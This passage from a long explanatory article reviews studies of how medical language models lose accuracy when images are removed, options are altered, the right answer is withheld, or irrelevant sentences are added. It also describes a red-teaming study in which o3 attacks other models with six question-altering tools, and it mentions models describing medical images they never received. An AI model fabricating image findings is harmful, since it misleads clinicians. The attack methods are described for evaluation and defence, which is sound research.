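| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 79.9 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.6 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

The small drops on JAMA questions without the images are not very worrying. Clinicians who rated the question sets for the study judged that a reader could solve most JAMA cases from the text alone, so a good doctor might also do nearly as well without the images. On the NEJM questions, GPT-5 fell from 80.89% to 67.56%, or from 601 correct answers to 502. About half of this 99-answer drop came from the 175 questions that needed the image.

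GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without the image, when blind guessing would give about 35. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so something in the text or the options must have helped.

A question can require an image and still have informative text. If the patient's age and symptoms rule out two of the five options, a guess among the remaining three will be right 33% of the time. This would account for most of the gap between 20% and 37.7%, and it would be legitimate inference from a partial case. The fair comparison is therefore with clinicians who read the same text without the image, but the preprint doesn't report their accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from shortcuts.

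GPT-5 clearly got some information from the images, because it gave 50 more correct answers with them than without them. It may have used them even on questions it could answer without them, just as a dermatologist who can guess a diagnosis over the phone will still look at the rash when the patient comes in. But the second test does show that the 66.3% score overstates how well GPT-5 reads images, because the model could reach more than half of that score without seeing any.

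GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often declined to choose an answer when the image was missing, which exact-match scoring counts as an error. For a doctor who had forgotten to attach a scan, declining would be the most helpful reply in the table. Researchers have also seen frontier models describe medical images they had not been given, with a bias towards signs of disease, which is another reason to prefer a refusal.

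The same problem affects the robustness score that the Microsoft team calculated for each model. For the first test, the score treats the average drop in accuracy, weighted by the number of questions, as a measure of fragility:

GPT-5: (1,141 × 3.68 + 743 × 13.33) / (100 × 1,884) ≈ 0.07

GPT-4o: (1,141 × 1.05 + 743 × 29.62) / (100 × 1,884) ≈ 0.12

GPT-4o is rated the more fragile model. But a model that depends on images should lose accuracy when they are removed, and the second test's part of the score penalises models for doing well without them. This makes the combined score hard to interpret, so it is better to look at each test separately.

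### Shuffled and replaced options

The answer options might explain some of the correct guesses that the question text does not. In the third test, the Microsoft team shuffled the options of the 175 questions. This shouldn't matter to anyone who knows the answer, but it would lower the score of a model that had memorized the letter of the correct option or tended to pick certain positions.

Without the image, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 33.1% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's stayed at 33.7%. The team takes these drops as a sign that models rely on the format or position of the answers. With the image, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which the team suggests happened because the model used the image more once the cues in the text were weaker.

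The changes seem too small to support that conclusion. GPT-5's fall was ten questions out of 175, and its rise was eight. Chance alone could produce changes of this size, and the preprint reports no repeat run with the original order to show how much the answers vary without a shuffle. o4-mini even did slightly worse with the image after the shuffle. At most, the third test suggests that position played a minor role.

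The fourth test gave much clearer results. The team kept the right answer in each question and replaced one, two, three or all four of the wrong options with new ones.

| Accuracy (%) by number of wrong options replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no image | 37.7 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 24.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | 37.1 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 26.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5, with image | 66.3 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
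| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image | 67.4 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 82.3 | 92.6 |

Without the image, GPT-5 did no better than blind guessing once all four wrong options had been replaced. The o3 and o4-mini models also scored at or just below 20%. So whatever had helped the models guess must have depended on the original wrong options.

This is evidence against the simplest kind of memorization. If GPT-5 had memorized that the answer to a certain question was sarcoidosis, it could still have picked sarcoidosis from among four new options. The exception is when the text is as short as "What is the diagnosis?" Many questions then look the same, and only the list of options identifies the one the model was trained on, so replacing the list would also remove the cue for recalling the answer.

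The other likely explanation is elimination. Students who haven't studied know that the right answer often resembles several of the wrong ones, because the question's author wrote them to be similar. A model may have learned to use this resemblance, which no longer helps once the similar options are replaced. Or it may have correctly used the text to rule out two of the original options, but couldn't rule out the new ones because they fitted the text too well. The fourth test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

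When GPT-5 could see the images, replacing the wrong answers had the opposite effect, raising its accuracy from 66% to 91%. The preprint describes the new options as plausible, but they must have been easier to reject for anyone who could see the image. Because the images stayed the same, neither score measures only how well GPT-5 reads medical images, and scores on other image benchmarks can also depend on which wrong answers are offered.

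In a variant of this test, the team replaced one wrong option with the word "unknown". With the image missing, "unknown" was a reasonable choice, but it still counted as wrong. GPT-5 chose the answer marked correct more often than before (42.9% against 37.7%), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (45.7% against 37.1%) and o4-mini. Only o3 scored lower, by a small margin. Most of the models seem to have treated "unknown" as an option to rule out, which made it easier to guess among the rest.

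One further test swapped the image for one that supported a wrong option, and another checked whether the models' written reasoning was sound.

### Questions without a right answer

Exam questions always include the right answer, so a model never has to reject all the options. In *Fidelity of medical reasoning in large language models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the right answer in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should notice that it was missing from the list.

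In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, and reported that the largest fall in accuracy was 38%. They write that earlier researchers attributed such failures to pattern matching, in which models look for answers that resemble their training text instead of reasoning about the patient.

The heparin question shows why "none of the other answers" is a useful correct option in a test. A student who calculates a loading dose of 1,500 units and finds only 30, 3,000 and 6,000 on the list can confidently choose it, but a student who planned to pick the most typical-looking dose would not know what to choose.

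The man with painful urination is a harder case. With chlamydia removed, the options are lupus, syphilis, tuberculosis and "none of the other answers". Tuberculosis is an unlikely diagnosis after three days of symptoms and unprotected sex, but it fits the urine findings, so a careful student might hesitate. To answer the original question, a student only had to pick the best option. The altered one also requires deciding whether the best remaining option is good enough, and a student who answered the original correctly could be unsure about that.

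Using "none of the other answers" changes the task, and it may well make questions harder for people too. Researchers could test this by giving the original questions to one group of doctors and the altered ones to a similar group, then comparing the fall in the doctors' scores with the models' fall. If the doctors also lost 30 points, the models' fall would mostly reflect the difficulty of this kind of question, whereas a loss of only 5 would be strong evidence that the models had relied on seeing a familiar answer.

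Without that comparison, the study shows only that high MedQA scores depend partly on the guarantee that the right answer is on the list, and that some of these models' scores depended on it heavily. With only 68 questions, each one accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### Accuracy and abstention in CLEAR

Guo and colleagues ran a much larger version of this experiment in 2026. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The questions came from MedQA; MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams; and the JAMA Clinical Challenges, which describe complicated real cases and ask "What would you do next?" From each set, the open models answered 1,200 questions and the OpenAI models answered 400.

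The team first varied the number of wrong options. With one wrong option, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered more than 90% of MedQA questions correctly, and every model did worse as the number of wrong options increased. Qwen 2.5 72B lost 7 points with a second wrong option and 4 more with a third, while the smallest Qwen 2.5 model lost 14 and then 7. Some decline is inevitable because blind guessing gets 50% right with two options and 25% with four, so part of any multiple-choice score comes from the number of options.

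The team then replaced the right answer with an option to abstain, worded as "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". With three wrong options from a JAMA case, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%. Otherwise, they picked a wrong option. All four Gemma 3 models and three of the four Qwen 2.5 models chose "None of the Above" less often than the 25% expected from random guessing.

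The wording of the abstention option made a large difference. GPT-5.2 abstained in about half of the JAMA cases when the option was "None of the Above", but in only 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues argue that all three options have the same practical effect, since each avoids a wrong answer. They conclude that models are reluctant to admit uncertainty or ask for help.

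That may be true, but the three phrases don't mean the same thing. Suppose GPT-5.2 correctly concludes from a case that the patient needs a biopsy, but biopsy isn't among the options. "None of the Above" would be accurate, whereas "I don't know" would be false. Some of the drop from 50% to 25% could come from models that had reached an answer, whether or not it was correct. However, the options they picked instead were still wrong.

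Guo and colleagues also offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know" alongside three wrong options. They told the models to choose "None of the Above" if they could rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they weren't sure. The table shows the averages for all 17 models. The middle column is 100 minus the other two.

| Average choices (%) | Wrong option | "None of the Above" | "I don't know" |
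|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| MedQA | 52 | 39 | 9 |
| JAMA cases | 71 | 24 | 5 |
| Random guessing | 60 | 20 | 20 |

On the JAMA cases, the average model picked a wrong answer more often than a random guesser would have. These averages mostly reflect small open models, but the larger models also rarely chose "I don't know". GPT-5.2 chose it in fewer than 1% of cases and GPT-4o in fewer than 3%.

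Guo and colleagues report that offering "I don't know" as an option can make models choose wrong answers more often. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weak. When it answered directly, its rate of wrong choices rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. When it wrote out a chain of thought first, the rate fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. Much of this variation could be noise, since each set had 400 questions and the model ran at a temperature of 0.7.

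#### The gap between the two rates

CLEAR's main measure is the "humility deficit", a model's accuracy when the right answer is present minus its abstention rate when the right answer is absent. Guo and colleagues found that this gap tends to grow with model size and conclude that building larger models won't solve the problem.

A model can do better than another on both parts and still have a larger deficit. With three wrong options, a model that guesses at random gets 25% on both parts, so its deficit is zero. A model with 85% accuracy and 50% abstention (invented numbers) has a deficit of 35 points. The deficit grows with model size partly because the smallest models were close to guessing. This growth shows that abstention improves more slowly than accuracy, but the deficit shouldn't be used to rank models by how cautious they are.

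In Guo and colleagues' results for the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 abstained more often than GPT-4o and far more often than the Gemma models. They nevertheless write in their discussion that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models and that the newest models are the least humble.

They suspect that training on human feedback is the cause, because it rewards models for being helpful and might teach them that any answer is better than none. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training, so the experiment can't confirm it.

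#### Objections to CLEAR

The most serious problem is that some of the options scored as wrong may be reasonable. The JAMA cases ask what to do next, and a patient can have more than one reasonable next step. Suppose the best option is a biopsy and the second best is a scan. If the biopsy is removed, a doctor who had to choose between the scan and "None of the Above" might well order the scan. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how close the wrong options were to the right answer. Reasonable alternatives could be one reason why abstention was lowest on the JAMA cases, and this possibility makes the 50% figure for GPT-5.2 hard to interpret.

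The conditions were also unusual, because models giving direct answers had to reply with a single token and could not check the options one by one. Writing a chain of thought first helped a little, raising the average abstention rate by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. But it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on MedQA by 11.5 points. That is strange because the model scored 94.2% on MedQA in the comparison with clinical tools, and something about the prompts may have lowered its accuracy. Like the earlier study, CLEAR reports no results from doctors on the altered questions.

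Two further checks would help, even without doctors. Researchers could replace a wrong option with "None of the Above" in questions that still contain the right answer, to see whether a model picks the new option too readily or avoids it altogether. They could also ask each question without any options. If a model names chlamydia without options but chooses tuberculosis from a list that omits chlamydia, it has read the patient's findings correctly but failed to reject the list. If it can't name chlamydia without options, there is reason to doubt its original correct answer.

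Despite these problems, the results matter for one common situation. A doctor might type a case into a chatbot and ask whether it is lupus, syphilis or tuberculosis, because those came to mind. If none of them fits well and chlamydia is more likely, a useful reply would say so. A chatbot conversation leaves much more room for such a reply than a one-token answer, so the error rates in CLEAR probably don't carry over directly. But an ordinary exam score provides no evidence that the model would correct the doctor's list, since every exam question listed the right answer among its options.

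## Irrelevant details that change the answer

Patients and their relatives say many things during a consultation that are unrelated to the illness, and some of these remarks end up in the text that a model reads. Software that drafts notes from a recorded visit may make this more common. An invariant model gives the same answer with or without such remarks. Some details, such as a patient's tone or a relative's opinion, are hard to classify because a doctor might reasonably give them some weight, so the clearest tests use sentences that no clinician would count as evidence.

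### Sentences built from a wrong option

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added an irrelevant sentence to each MedQA test question to create MedDistractQA. GPT-4o wrote each sentence by taking a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong option and using it in a way that had no bearing on the patient. One version of the set uses the term in a joke or figure of speech, or with another meaning, as in a remark that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. The other version attaches a medical fact to a bystander, such as a relative, friend or pet.

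One question describes a 46-year-old man found on the floor outside his apartment. He is drowsy, smells of alcohol, slurs his words and walks unsteadily, and his reflexes are weak. His pulse, breathing, blood pressure and pupils are normal. His blood alcohol is 0.04%, half the usual US limit for driving, which is too low to explain his symptoms. The answer choices are low blood sugar, alcohol, cannabis and benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam). Benzodiazepines fit best.

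In the added sentence, the patient's aunt has a friend who often carries candy because she gets low blood sugar. GPT-4o correctly noted that the blood alcohol was low, but then treated the candy as evidence of low blood sugar and chose that answer, even though the candy belonged to someone the patient may never have met.

In another question, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and cloudy red urine, and the test-taker must say what kind of virus is responsible. The added sentence is a joke about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o described the joke as a hint and chose single-stranded DNA, even though it wrote that the virus it was considering doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

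Models may be treating irrelevant details as hints. Examiners choose the details in a vignette, so a test-taker may sensibly wonder why an odd sentence is there. A model trained on many exam questions could have picked up the same habit, which would do little harm in a real exam but is a bad way to read clinical notes. Some doctors might be misled by the odd sentences too.

Every model that Vishwanath and colleagues tested lost accuracy. The falls ranged from 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points with the figures of speech and from 1.3 to 17.9 with the bystanders. Proprietary models lost much less on average than open ones, whose weights anyone can download:

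| Average fall in accuracy (points) | Figure of speech | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| General open models | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Medical open models | 10.0 | 9.0 |

A fall of 3.8 points is about 48 of the 1,273 questions.

Extra training on medical text made no clear difference. Two of the medical models, Meerkat and UltraMedical, came from the same version of Llama 3. The irrelevant sentences affected Meerkat less than the original model. They seemed to affect UltraMedical slightly more, though that could be chance. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect either.

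The effect also varied by subject. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on diagnosis questions but rose by 2 on legal and ethical ones. The wrong options in an ethics question are usually courses of action, and it is probably harder to write a distracting sentence about a course of action than about a disease.

### Retrieved textbook passages

Vishwanath and colleagues suspected that the text a clinical tool finds in its search step (retrieval-augmented generation) could also distract a model. For each MedQA question, they searched *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, for passages with similar content and added them to the prompt. Most models did worse with the passages, and the changes ranged from a drop of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9.

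A passage can be accurate and on topic but still concern the wrong disease. A search for the man with painful urination might bring up a page on tuberculosis of the urinary tract, which correctly describes urine findings like his and so makes one of the wrong options look better. The models had also probably learned much of the textbook's content during training, so the passages offered little new information.

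Models that lost more accuracy from the distracting sentences also tended to lose more from the textbook passages, which Vishwanath and colleagues take as a sign of a shared weakness. But the link was weak, with one loss explaining less than a fifth of the variation in the other, so longer prompts or gaps in the textbook may have contributed. MedQA includes questions on childbirth, psychiatry and basic science, which a textbook of internal medicine covers only briefly.

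The result means that a score obtained without search may not carry over to a product that uses search, even when everything the search finds is true. It doesn't show that searching makes today's clinical tools worse, because it comes from one textbook and one fairly simple search method, with models from early 2025 or before. A search can also supply facts that a model couldn't have learned, such as a guideline published last month.

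### Choosing the most misleading sentence

MedDistractQA uses whatever sentence GPT-4o happened to write. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, built a harsher set called MEDQA-TD by writing many sentences for each question and keeping the most damaging one. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for all the steps:

1. The model writes eight candidate sentences for each wrong option, which makes 24 for a question with three wrong options. It does this once for figures of speech and once for bystanders.
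2. It then judges which options each candidate brings to mind, without trying to solve the question. Candidates that point to the correct option, or to no option at all, drop out.
3. It answers the question with each remaining candidate added, and the researchers read off how probable it considers each option.
4. They keep the candidate with the highest value of log(probability of a wrong option) − log(probability of the correct option).

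Suppose that with one remark added, the model gives the correct option a probability of 65% and the strongest wrong option 25% (invented numbers). The score is ln(0.25/0.65) ≈ −0.96, and the answer is still right. With another remark, the correct option gets 30% and the wrong one 60%. The score is ln(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.69, which is above zero because the answer is now wrong. The second remark goes into the test, at the end of the case, just before the question.

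Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the altered questions. Neither thought that any added sentence changed the correct answer.

Hong and colleagues then tested nine open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of six of them, averaged over the two kinds of sentence.

| Accuracy (%) | MedQA | MedDistractQA | MEDQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
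| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| Phi-4 | 70.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3 | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 74.6 | 65.5 | 55.1 |

All nine models lost between 19 and 32 points when each kind of sentence was added to the questions. Most of the new wrong answers were the option that the added sentence was written to promote. Qwen3-8B, for example, chose that option on 18% of the original questions and on 60% of those with a bystander sentence. The extra length alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the losses.

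### Blocking a sentence inside the model

In one MEDQA-TD question, the correct answer is smudge cells, which are white blood cells that burst when a technician spreads the blood on a slide. One of the wrong options is teardrop cells, and the question includes an added sentence about the patient's aunt, whose parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. With this sentence, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. When it reasoned step by step, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue and gave the same wrong answer.

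This may be why telling the model to ignore irrelevant text does so little. The model had already labelled the remark irrelevant, but the remark still affected its answer. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a remedy that doesn't depend on what the model writes about a sentence.

An LLM processes each token using the tokens before it, and numbers called attention weights determine how much it takes from each one. Hong and colleagues block a sentence by setting every attention weight from later text to that sentence to zero. The sentence stays in the prompt but can no longer affect the answer, so any change in the answer shows how the sentence had affected it.

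The researchers first tried blocking the irrelevant sentence when they knew which one it was. Across four open models, average accuracy on MEDQA-TD rose from about 41% to 64%, close to the 65% the models scored on the original questions.

Irrelevant sentences written to point to the correct option raised accuracy to 78.5%, nearly 14 points above the score on the original questions. An irrelevant remark can therefore also lead a model to the correct answer for a bad reason. Blocking these sentences brought accuracy back down to 65%, as expected if they no longer affected the models' answers.

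A cruder remedy failed this second check. Earlier researchers had linked distraction to particular attention heads, which are parts of the model that each compute their own set of weights. Switching off a selection of heads raised accuracy on MEDQA-TD to 58.8%, but accuracy dropped to 32.9% when the remark pointed to the correct option. The remark still affected the models' answers, but it now steered them away from whatever it mentioned.

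#### Finding the sentence to block

Nobody marks the irrelevant sentences in ordinary use, so EXCISE, the method that gives the paper its name, has to find them. It starts by measuring how much each sentence influences the answer:

influence = lead with the full text − lead with the sentence blocked

The lead is the model's internal score for its preferred option minus its score for the runner-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teardrop cells lead smudge cells by 2.0. If blocking the parrot changes the lead to −1.5, the parrot's influence is the drop of 3.5. If blocking the blood count only reduces the lead to 1.6, the blood count's influence is 0.4, so the parrot is the candidate for blocking.

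The most influential sentence in an unaltered case is often the key finding, so influence alone is not enough to identify an irrelevant detail. When Hong and colleagues blocked the most influential sentence in every question, three models lost 8 to 10 points on the original MedQA.

EXCISE therefore also measures how poorly the sentence fits the rest of the case. The model reads the sentence by itself and then the rest of the case by itself, and turns each into a long list of numbers. After removing a pattern that nearly all sentences share, EXCISE calculates how similar the two lists are. It does the same for every other sentence and compares the results:

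misfit = (average similarity of the other sentences − similarity of this sentence) / standard deviation of the others

If the other sentences have an average similarity of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the parrot sentence has a similarity of 0.10, its misfit is 3. A blood count sentence with a similarity of 0.38 has a misfit of only 0.2. EXCISE blocks the most influential sentence if its misfit is above a threshold, which was 1 for two of the three main models and 0.5 for the third.

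The two scores work well together because distracting sentences usually fit worse than the rest of the question. When an added sentence turned a correct answer wrong, it was the worst-fitting sentence 78% to 93% of the time. In the original questions, the most influential sentence was the worst-fitting one only 12% to 13% of the time, slightly less than chance.

| Accuracy (%) without → with EXCISE | Original MedQA | MEDQA-TD |
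|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 → 61.7 | 33.7 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 → 59.6 | 40.7 → 57.4 |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0 → 61.5 | 37.7 → 59.2 |

The gains on MEDQA-TD were 16.7 to 22.8 points, while accuracy on the original questions fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text changed accuracy by half a point or less. Having the model rewrite the case without the irrelevant parts raised accuracy by 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 3 for Qwen3-8B, and it barely helped when the rewritten case still contained the distracting sentence.

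The small drop in accuracy on the original questions combines losses and gains. On Llama-3.1-8B, EXCISE made 6.4% of the correct answers wrong and corrected 4.7% of the wrong ones, or about four answers lost and two gained per 100 questions.

The method is far from clinical use, as Hong and colleagues say. It requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't offer for their commercial models, and it works only on questions with answer options. It also takes about 18 to 20 times as long as a single direct answer, though that is still under a second.

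A more basic problem is that an odd detail is sometimes the most important one. If the patient had pneumonia and lived with the parrot, a doctor would want to know, because parrots can pass on a lung infection called psittacosis. A sentence about a pet might fit poorly with a page of symptoms and scan results, so EXCISE could block it. MEDQA-TD can't measure how often this would happen, because all of its added sentences are irrelevant.

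### Old reports beside a chest X-ray

A model that reads a new scan in a hospital may also receive the patient's earlier reports, many of them about other parts of the body. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reports change the reading. The study used 1,000 chest X-rays from a hospital collection, half normal and half showing one of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. Each model received the X-ray with its accompanying text and had to say whether the patient had an abnormality.

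The team then added up to five older reports to the prompt, covering a brain MRI, an abdominal CT scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. GPT-5 had written them all, under an instruction to make them normal if the new X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa.

| Accuracy | No old reports | With old reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
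| MedGemma (4B) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The old reports turned at most 2.8% of GPT-5's correct answers wrong, at most 1.2% of Gemini's, and up to 18.8% of MedGemma 1.5's. The two proprietary models also gave nearly the same answers across four wordings of the request, while some of the open models often changed theirs.

This test is more realistic than adding a remark about a parrot, but some of the old reports were relevant. Radiologists routinely compare a new chest X-ray with the last one. A normal X-ray from six months ago doesn't rule out a new problem, but it is a fair reason to re-examine a doubtful shadow. Some of the changed answers may therefore have come from giving too much weight to a relevant report.

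The good results for GPT-5 and Gemini are also weak evidence of how well they read the image. In another part of the study, both scored 0.83 with the text, whether or not they also had the X-ray. When the team replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5 fell to 0.18 and Gemini to 0.17, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. The models were mainly good at telling the current text from the old reports and had little protection against errors in it, though a doctor might also trust a written report over a faint shadow.

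### An attacker with six tools

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Nature Health, July 2026), Pan, Jian and colleagues red-teamed 16 models from 2024 and 2025, deliberately attacking them to find their weaknesses. Under attack, the median model got wrong 94% of the MedQA questions it had previously answered correctly. The most robust, OpenAI's o4-mini, still got 69% wrong.

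For each model, the team took 100 questions it had answered correctly. Another model, o3, then played the attacker. It had six tools for changing a question:

| Tool | What it does to the question |
|---|---|
| Narrative distraction | Adds irrelevant remarks |
| Cognitive bait | Adds opinions or habits that favour a wrong option |
| Answer negation | Replaces the right answer with "None of the options are correct" |
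| Choice expansion | Raises the number of options to eight or nine |
| Question inversion | Asks for all the options that are wrong |
| Physiological impossibility | Inserts an impossible value that the model has to report |

The attacker saw the model's reply after each attempt. If the reply was correct, the attacker could try another tool or combine several, for up to five rounds. It stopped as soon as the model made a mistake.

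Only narrative distraction tests whether a model ignores irrelevant details, so the 94% is not a failure rate for irrelevant details. Inverting the question was the most damaging tool, with an average failure rate of 60%, so irrelevant remarks had a lower average. An inverted question is also harder, because a model has to name every wrong option and gets no credit for finding three out of four.

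All the altered questions also included an instruction that more than one option could be correct. This instruction alone lowered the scores of MedGemma and two other open models by more than 35 points, so some of their later failures may have had little to do with the attacker's edits. The instruction could also cause a sound answer to be marked wrong.

The study's preprint, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), includes a question of this kind from the tests of o3. It asks which signalling molecule makes the immune cells of a boy with asthma switch to another type of antibody. The attacker added that the boy has a cousin whose favourite number is 13, and one of the options is interleukin-13. The usual textbook answer is interleukin-4, but interleukin-13 promotes the same switch. A model told that several options can be correct might reasonably pick both, even without the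 detail about the cousin.

Pan and colleagues suggest that high exam scores may reflect superficial memorization. Their results are compatible with that, but a student who knew the medicine well could also answer an inverted question with nine options incorrectly. In the preprint, they grade the tools by how closely each resembles something that happens in care, rating inversion, negation and extra options as low, irrelevant remarks as medium, and impossible values and misleading opinions as high.

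The team also attacked the six best models on 192 health conversations from HealthBench, using the three tools that don't need answer options. On average, 76% of the new replies failed a physician-written criterion that the model had met before. The attacker had only one attempt per conversation, but it designed each edit to make the model fail one particular criterion. The average also again includes misleading opinions and impossible values as well as irrelevant remarks.

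The failures are consistent across runs. In three runs of the full MedQA attack, o3 failed on an average of 77.3% of questions, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A determined attacker can therefore reliably make these models fail, though most doctors and patients are not trying to make them fail.

### Worst cases and ordinary practice

Searching for failures changes what a percentage means. Suppose that one irrelevant sentence, picked at random, turns 5% of a model's correct answers wrong. If a tester tries 24 sentences on each question and keeps the most damaging one, the share of questions with at least one successful sentence could be as high as:

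1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

This assumes that the sentences succeed or fail independently. In practice, if one sentence doesn't change the model's answer to a question, the next is less likely to change it, so the real figure would be lower. But the same model could still have a failure rate of 5% in one study and something like 50% in another, depending only on how many sentences the testers tried on each question.

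Repeated rounds have a similar effect. o4-mini failed on 69% of questions within five rounds. If the attacker had the same independent chance of success in every round, a chance of about 21% would produce that result. The actual chance was not constant, since the attacker combined more tools in later rounds, and o4-mini rarely failed on the first attempt.

Hong and colleagues measured part of this effect directly, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Choosing the best wrong option to promote lowered scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points more than promoting one at random, and choosing the most damaging wording lowered them by about as much again. Together, these two choices account for roughly 7 to 12 points of the loss on MEDQA-TD, which averaged 21 points for Llama and 30 for Qwen. All nine models scored 4 to 10 points higher when the added sentence came at the start or in the middle of the case than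 when it came at the end.

Ordinary notes also differ from the test in that they contain many irrelevant remarks, few of which match a rival diagnosis. Hong and colleagues added up to three remarks that shared no important words with the answer options. These had little influence of their own. Blocking one changed the answer in 10% to 14% of questions, compared with 8% to 10% for an ordinary sentence from the case and 31% to 42% for the distracting sentence. Adding them also weakened the distracting sentence's effect, and accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points. So small talk may generally do little harm, and the danger probably comes from the occasional remark that names a plausible wrong answer.

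How often such remarks cause errors in practice depends on how common they are, which none of these tests measures. If one note in 20 contained such a remark, and the remark made 10% of otherwise correct answers wrong, 0.5% of all otherwise correct answers would become wrong. If half of all notes contained one, the figure would be 5%. These figures are guesses. Researchers could measure the effect by asking clinicians to mark the irrelevant sentences in a random sample of real notes, then comparing a model's answers with and without those sentences.

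Worst-case tests are still useful. A few clear examples are enough to show a hospital that an irrelevant remark, such as one about a parrot, can mislead a model. Researchers comparing remedies need a test that models often fail.

### Robustness in stronger models

Stronger models are less affected by irrelevant details. In MedDistractQA, a model's score on the original questions explained about half of the variation in how much accuracy it lost when irrelevant details were added, and proprietary reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed their answers when they received old reports. The trend is probably real, since it appears with different kinds of irrelevant text. Newer models may well do better still, but none of these four studies tested a model released after mid-2026.

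However, a small loss on an easy test doesn't show that a model can ignore irrelevant details. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7 points on MedDistractQA and 21 on MEDQA-TD, though both tests use the same questions and the same kinds of sentence. The proprietary models that lost about 4 points on MedDistractQA might also lose much more when the added sentences are carefully selected, but Hong and colleagues tested only open models. Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3-8B's loss on MEDQA-TD from 30 points to 20.

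Stronger models may also resist distraction because they are surer of their answers rather than better at ignoring irrelevant details. Hong and colleagues took the questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and sorted them by the correct option's lead over the option that an added sentence promoted. The added sentence switched 57% to 78% of answers to the promoted option in the quarter of questions with the narrowest lead, and 10% to 25% in the quarter with the widest.

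A model that scores 97% on MedQA probably favors its answer over the alternatives by a wide margin on most of the questions, so a stray remark is unlikely to change its answers. The margin could be much narrower on a difficult real case. Doctors are most likely to want advice when two diagnoses seem about equally likely, and in the tests on Llama and Qwen, an irrelevant sentence most often changed the answer when the choice was similarly close.

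## Tone, identity and other people's opinions about the patient

The shape of a parrot's feathers is not evidence of a blood disease, so a model that changes its answer because of it has made a mistake. Other details are harder to judge because their relevance depends on the case. A patient's sex rarely matters for a sprained wrist, but it does matter when a 25-year-old has sudden pain low in the abdomen. A doctor has to consider an ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the womb) in a woman and a twisted testicle in a man, so a model that listed the same causes for both patients would be failing to use relevant information.

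Tone is less clear-cut. A patient who calls a headache really awful may be in more pain than one who just mentions a headache, or may just write that way. A doctor can watch the patient or ask another question, but a model that gets a single message has only the wording. It could reasonably treat strong words as a slight sign of severity.

A relative's view that the symptoms are mild is usually weak evidence and shouldn't outweigh a finding that points to an emergency. In psychiatry, though, relatives can be the best source of information. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, note that some people with mania or paranoia don't realise they are ill, so recognising the illness often depends on what others have noticed.

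### When a changed answer is an error

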